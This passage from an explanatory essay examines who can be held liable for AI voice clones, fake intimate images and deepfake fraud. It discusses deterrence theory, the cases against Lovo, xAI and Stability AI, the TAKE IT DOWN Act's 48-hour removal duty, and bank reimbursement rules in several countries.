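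Labeling a voice as synthetic does not give the voice actor his job back either. The third question, about consent, is the one that matters for both of them, and no one can answer it from a mark in the file.

EU law now treats marking and consent as separate requirements. A provider complies with the marking rule by making its output detectable as artificial, but this does not exempt it from the ban on systems that make intimate images without explicit consent. The ban took effect on the day the grace period for marking expired, and its maximum fine is more than twice that for breaking the marking rule (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

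## Who can be made to pay or to remove a copy

Once a fake picture of the pupil is going round his school, the measures meant to prevent it have failed, and only liability (legal responsibility for harm) remains. A court can order someone to compensate him or take the picture down, and it can send the person who made it to prison. Liability may also deter copying, because people who expect to pay compensation for a copy are less likely to make one or help others make it.

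### When the threat works

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual theory of deterrence in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. In its simplest form, a threat stops someone who cares only about money if

p × L > G

Here G is what he expects to gain, L is what he would have to pay, and p is his own estimate of the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a fraudster expects to make £5,000 with a clone of the teacher's voice and thinks he has one chance in 100 of having to pay. The payment would need to exceed £500,000 to put him off. If he owns only £10,000, a court can't collect more than that, so his expected loss is at most £100 and he goes ahead.

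Lawyers and economists call a person who can't pay damages judgment-proof. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if they think the police will find them. The advertising agencies that a voice actor has to fear can pay damages, and an agency that uses a clone of his voice broadcasts the evidence in its own advertisement.

### The person who made the copy

A claimant or prosecutor must first prove who made or published the copy, and then whatever the particular law requires. Fraud requires a dishonest deception for gain, and defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The defendant can reply that the person copied had agreed, that the copy was obvious satire or that somebody else made it.

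Prosecutors often use laws that are not about AI. The fake recording of the Maryland principal began circulating in January 2024, and police arrested the athletic director that April. A year later he entered an Alford plea, accepting that the evidence could convict him but not admitting guilt. He received a four-month sentence for disrupting school operations, an offence that does not depend on any right the principal had in his own voice.

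The Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how David Sanchez, from Florida, convinced the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that the online streamer N3ON had agreed to promote it. He opened accounts in the streamer's name, signed agreements as him and sent a cloned voice recording to confirm the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison in November 2026. Aggravated identity theft requires using another person's identity without lawful authority, so N3ON's lack of consent helped to convict Sanchez even though other people lost the money.

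In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. IAPP notes that the criminal provision took effect immediately, on 19 May 2025. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. If it shows a child, they must prove an intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or a sexual motive. If a classmate posted a fake nude of the pupil "as a joke", prosecutors could use the joke as evidence of an intent to humiliate.

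Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio received the first sentence under the act, 15 years, on 8 September 2026. His sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary offender can expect, because the act allows at most three years for publishing an image and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. He had posted more than 700 images to a site devoted to such abuse.

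He is also a poor example of deterrence because he went on harassing his victims after his first arrest and release. Becker's theory is about people who weigh the consequences, and some offenders evidently don't.

Most offenders probably face a much smaller risk of arrest than someone who threatens women he knows. xAI stated in a court filing, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though the true rate may be higher because several reports can concern one person and arrests take time. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts expect such prosecutions to get harder.

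### Charging whoever could have prevented it

If the person who made the copy can't be found or can't pay, the victim bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less than paying for the harm.

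Suppose a £10,000 filter would stop an image service from producing 200 fake nudes that each do £1,000 of harm. The filter is worth buying, because it prevents £200,000 of harm. The company saves £10,000 by leaving it out if it isn't liable for that harm, but saves £190,000 by installing it if it is. The 200 victims could not have prevented the harm themselves at any price, because they didn't know that anyone was using their photographs.

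But filters also block lawful pictures by mistake. If this one blocks 100,000 of them, each worth £2 to the person who wanted it, the total cost is £210,000 and the filter does more harm than good. The company would still install it, because disappointed users seldom sue. NetChoice's objection to the NO FAKES bill therefore applies to intermediaries in general, since they pay for the bad copies they let through but for hardly any of the good material they block. The problem is worst for general-purpose tools, because most of what people do with them is lawful.

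Neither argument settles who should pay in every case. That depends on how much harm the defendant could have prevented and how much legitimate use would have been blocked as a result. For example, preventing the harm from a site that exists only to make fake nude images of people would block almost no legitimate use.

### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, recorded scripts in 2019 and 2020 for customers on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Lehrman understood that his recordings were for academic research, but the customers were acting for Lovo, one of the voice companies that Consumer Reports later found relied on a tick box. The actors alleged that Lovo had cloned their voices and sold the clones to its subscribers.

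On 10 July 2025 a federal judge in New York let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) explains that the messages on Fiverr supported a breach of contract claim, because they suggested Lovo had used the recordings for more than the actors had agreed to. The actors could also pursue claims under New York's consumer protection law and its right of publicity, which requires written consent before a business uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade.

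The judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo* dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025). US copyright in a sound recording does not stop others from making a new recording that merely sounds like it, such as one made with a voice clone. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, Tushnet (2025) warns of the danger of not contracting properly with freelancers.

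This ruling only decided which claims could continue, and the actors may never get a finding that Lovo broke the law. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo filed for liquidation and that the judge paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another attempt to dismiss it. The company estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. If a thousand people had valid claims on the difference, each would get about $227 before legal costs. A company can also become unable to pay a judgment, and a start-up that may not survive a lawsuit has less reason to fear it.

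### Undressing apps and general image tools

The operators of undressing apps have a weak legal defence, but being hard to find protects them fairly well. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited sites. His investigators traced some of the owners through the search engines and payment companies they used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

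In June 2025 one defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Chiu later told Indicator that two defendants had settled, that he expected to win against at least three more because they had not responded, and that 11 sites had closed, at least in California. The suit plainly made some sites harder to reach, but it is less clear whether it reduced the number of fake nudes, since users could move to other sites.

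Liability is less clear for companies that make general-purpose tools. To win a negligence claim, a victim must usually show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused her harm as a result. A claim for defective design usually depends on whether a safer design was feasible. The company can answer that the user broke its rules and that no filter is perfect. In the United States it may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence is stronger for a site that displays a picture than for a company whose own model generated it, but courts have not settled the point.

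A lawsuit over Grok is testing these arguments. On 23 January 2026, women whom users had depicted in sexual images filed a proposed class action against xAI (now SpaceXAI), alleging that it had chosen to profit from the images instead of preventing them. A judge let the women keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Having to use their own names could deter people already humiliated by a fake from suing. On 28 September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

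Three Tennessee teenagers brought a separate suit over sexual images of children, and two more plaintiffs joined in July 2026. The complaint, as described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), alleges that one plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single photograph taken when she was about 11. It also alleges that the company sent only one report about her, left out the abusive images, and did not give the police the man's internet address despite repeated requests. If so, the company failed to provide information that only it could easily have provided. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

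xAI has tried to pass the cost back to a user. In July it sued a man who had been arrested over images he allegedly made with Grok, arguing that its terms of service oblige him to cover whatever his victims win from the company. Techdirt finds it odd for a company to sue someone for using a tool in a way it had made possible. Even if xAI wins, the clause is worth only as much as the man owns. Its more serious effect would be to let a company argue that users, not its own safeguards, are the proper place for the cost.

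Minnesota has gone furthest in holding toolmakers liable. Since 1 August 2026, a company that lets people make non-consensual nude images can owe $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. xAI calculated that 100,000 images would cost a business $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI argued that the law could also cover satire and harmless pictures of people in swimwear, and the US Justice Department supported it. On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

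xAI's objection deserves to be taken seriously. Techdirt, a critic of the company, considers the law far too broad and contrasts it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld the older law in 2020, largely because it applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without consent. The consent condition helped keep that law constitutional by separating harmful images from lawful ones.

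### Developers of open-weight models

The Tennessee teenagers have also sued Stability AI, which developed the Stable Diffusion image models, alleging that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on its technology. Stability AI did not run it and could not see what people asked the app for, so the teenagers must connect their injuries to decisions the company made before releasing the model.

The plaintiffs' best evidence may be Stability AI's own history. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, and some users complained of censorship. Researchers later found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that the company knew how to prevent the harm and stopped doing so for profit. Stability AI replies that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that it is "categorically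 wrong" to suggest that safety is not a top priority.

Even if a change of policy were proven, causation would still be hard to prove. The app's operator might have used another model or retrained a filtered one. The Justice Department said Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and it could be nearly impossible to prove which of them made a particular picture. A ruling against Stability AI might still persuade large developers to clean the training data of future models.

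### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

A platform can easily take down a fake, even if it can't prevent one. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers most sites and apps where users share material (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). Victims must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that they did not consent to its publication, but they don't have to identify the uploader or go to court.

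If a platform ignores a valid removal request, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC first wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and then warned 12 undressing services that they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. The letters were not formal findings of a violation. In September, the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged people to report platforms that had missed the deadline. Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of warnings, and it is too soon to judge how many pictures platforms have removed because of the duty.

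The act's penalties could lead platforms to remove too much. If keeping a post is worth $1 to a platform and the agency penalises one in every 100 failures to remove, ignoring a valid request costs the platform about $531 on average. The platform therefore saves money by deleting any post that has more than about one chance in 530 of being covered by the act, without paying to check. The act also protects platforms that delete lawful material in good faith and, unlike the NO FAKES bill, gives uploaders no procedure for getting a post restored.

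Free speech groups have warned that people will use the 48-hour deadline to censor material they dislike. The deadline still seems defensible for intimate images. Wrongly deleting a nude usually does less harm than leaving a fake one up over a weekend, and a platform can often see from the picture that the act might apply. The deadline would be harder to defend for political satire, for the reasons critics of the NO FAKES bill have given.

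The duty would help the pupil if someone posted the picture on a public platform. It does not help the teacher, whose cloned voice is being used to ask for money, because no intimate image is involved.

### The person who lost the money

During 2025, fraudsters ran Facebook advertisements with fabricated videos of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, appearing to recommend investment schemes. A right of publicity, or a law like the Danish bill, is designed for Carney's complaint that someone used his face and voice without permission, although he lost no money. If a retired man in Ontario believed one of the videos and sent $20,000, a law about likeness would give him no claim, because nobody copied him.

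A man who has just lost his savings to a fraudster can sue for deceit, but he doesn't know who the fraudster is. Finding out may not be enough, because a court normally needs proof that the defendant has received formal notice of the case. In December 2025 a US appeals court ruled that claimants could not give that notice by email to defendants in China, because China objects to service by post under the treaty that governs service abroad (Reed Smith's *After Smart Study* follows the consequences). However, *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) reports that another judge accepted electronic notice two months later, in Google's case against an alleged phishing group in China. Unlike Google, the man probably has no lawyers to make that sort of argument.

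The platform took money to show him the advertisement, so it is an obvious candidate to pay. It can check who its advertisers are, and its own ad-targeting system delivered the fake endorsement to him. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, the FTC asked for comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonating governments and businesses to such advertising practices, but this was only a consultation.

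### When the bank pays

If banks must reimburse victims, victims can recover their money without finding the fraudster. They must show that they were deceived, without having to prove that a voice was cloned. Countries differ mainly in how they treat payments that customers made themselves.

| Rules | Who pays when a customer is tricked into sending money | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 | Transfers between UK accounts only; the bank may deduct up to £100 |
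| EU, as negotiators agreed in November 2025 | The customer's bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank | The customer must report the fraud to the police and the bank |
| United States | Usually the customer | Federal law protects against transfers that someone else made without permission |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | Usually the customer | Banks and phone companies can owe compensation for some phishing, but not for payments the victim authorised |

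Of the four rules, only the British one would normally get money back for parents who sent £300 to a fake teacher. They would have to claim within 13 months, and the bank could refuse if they had been grossly negligent or had taken part in the fraud. Gross negligence is deliberately hard to prove, and banks can't use it against a customer whose vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist. Under the EU text, the same parents would get nothing, because the caller posed as a teacher, not their bank.

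Splitting the cost between the two banks follows Calabresi's reasoning fairly closely. The parents' bank can notice an unusual payment and delay it, while the receiving bank can see what no parent could know, that a new account is collecting money from strangers and passing it on within minutes. If only the parents' bank paid, the receiving bank would have little financial reason to look for such accounts.

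Critics reply that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, and that banks will recover the cost by raising charges or delaying honest payments. The first worry seems overstated for most people, who want to avoid being robbed even if they expect a refund, though the £100 deduction may encourage some care with small sums. The second is a real drawback, much like a filter blocking lawful pictures. EU negotiators tried to spread the cost of refunds more widely by making online platforms repay banks if the platforms had known about fraudulent content and left it up. An Australian act of 2025 goes further and allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and platforms together, with compensation for victims if the companies neglect those duties.

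All these schemes apply only when a payment passes through a bank that the rules cover. The British scheme excludes transfers abroad, so it would not have helped the retired man if he had lived in Leeds and sent his money directly to a foreign account. The organisers who thought they had hired N3ON paid in cryptocurrency, so no bank owed them anything.
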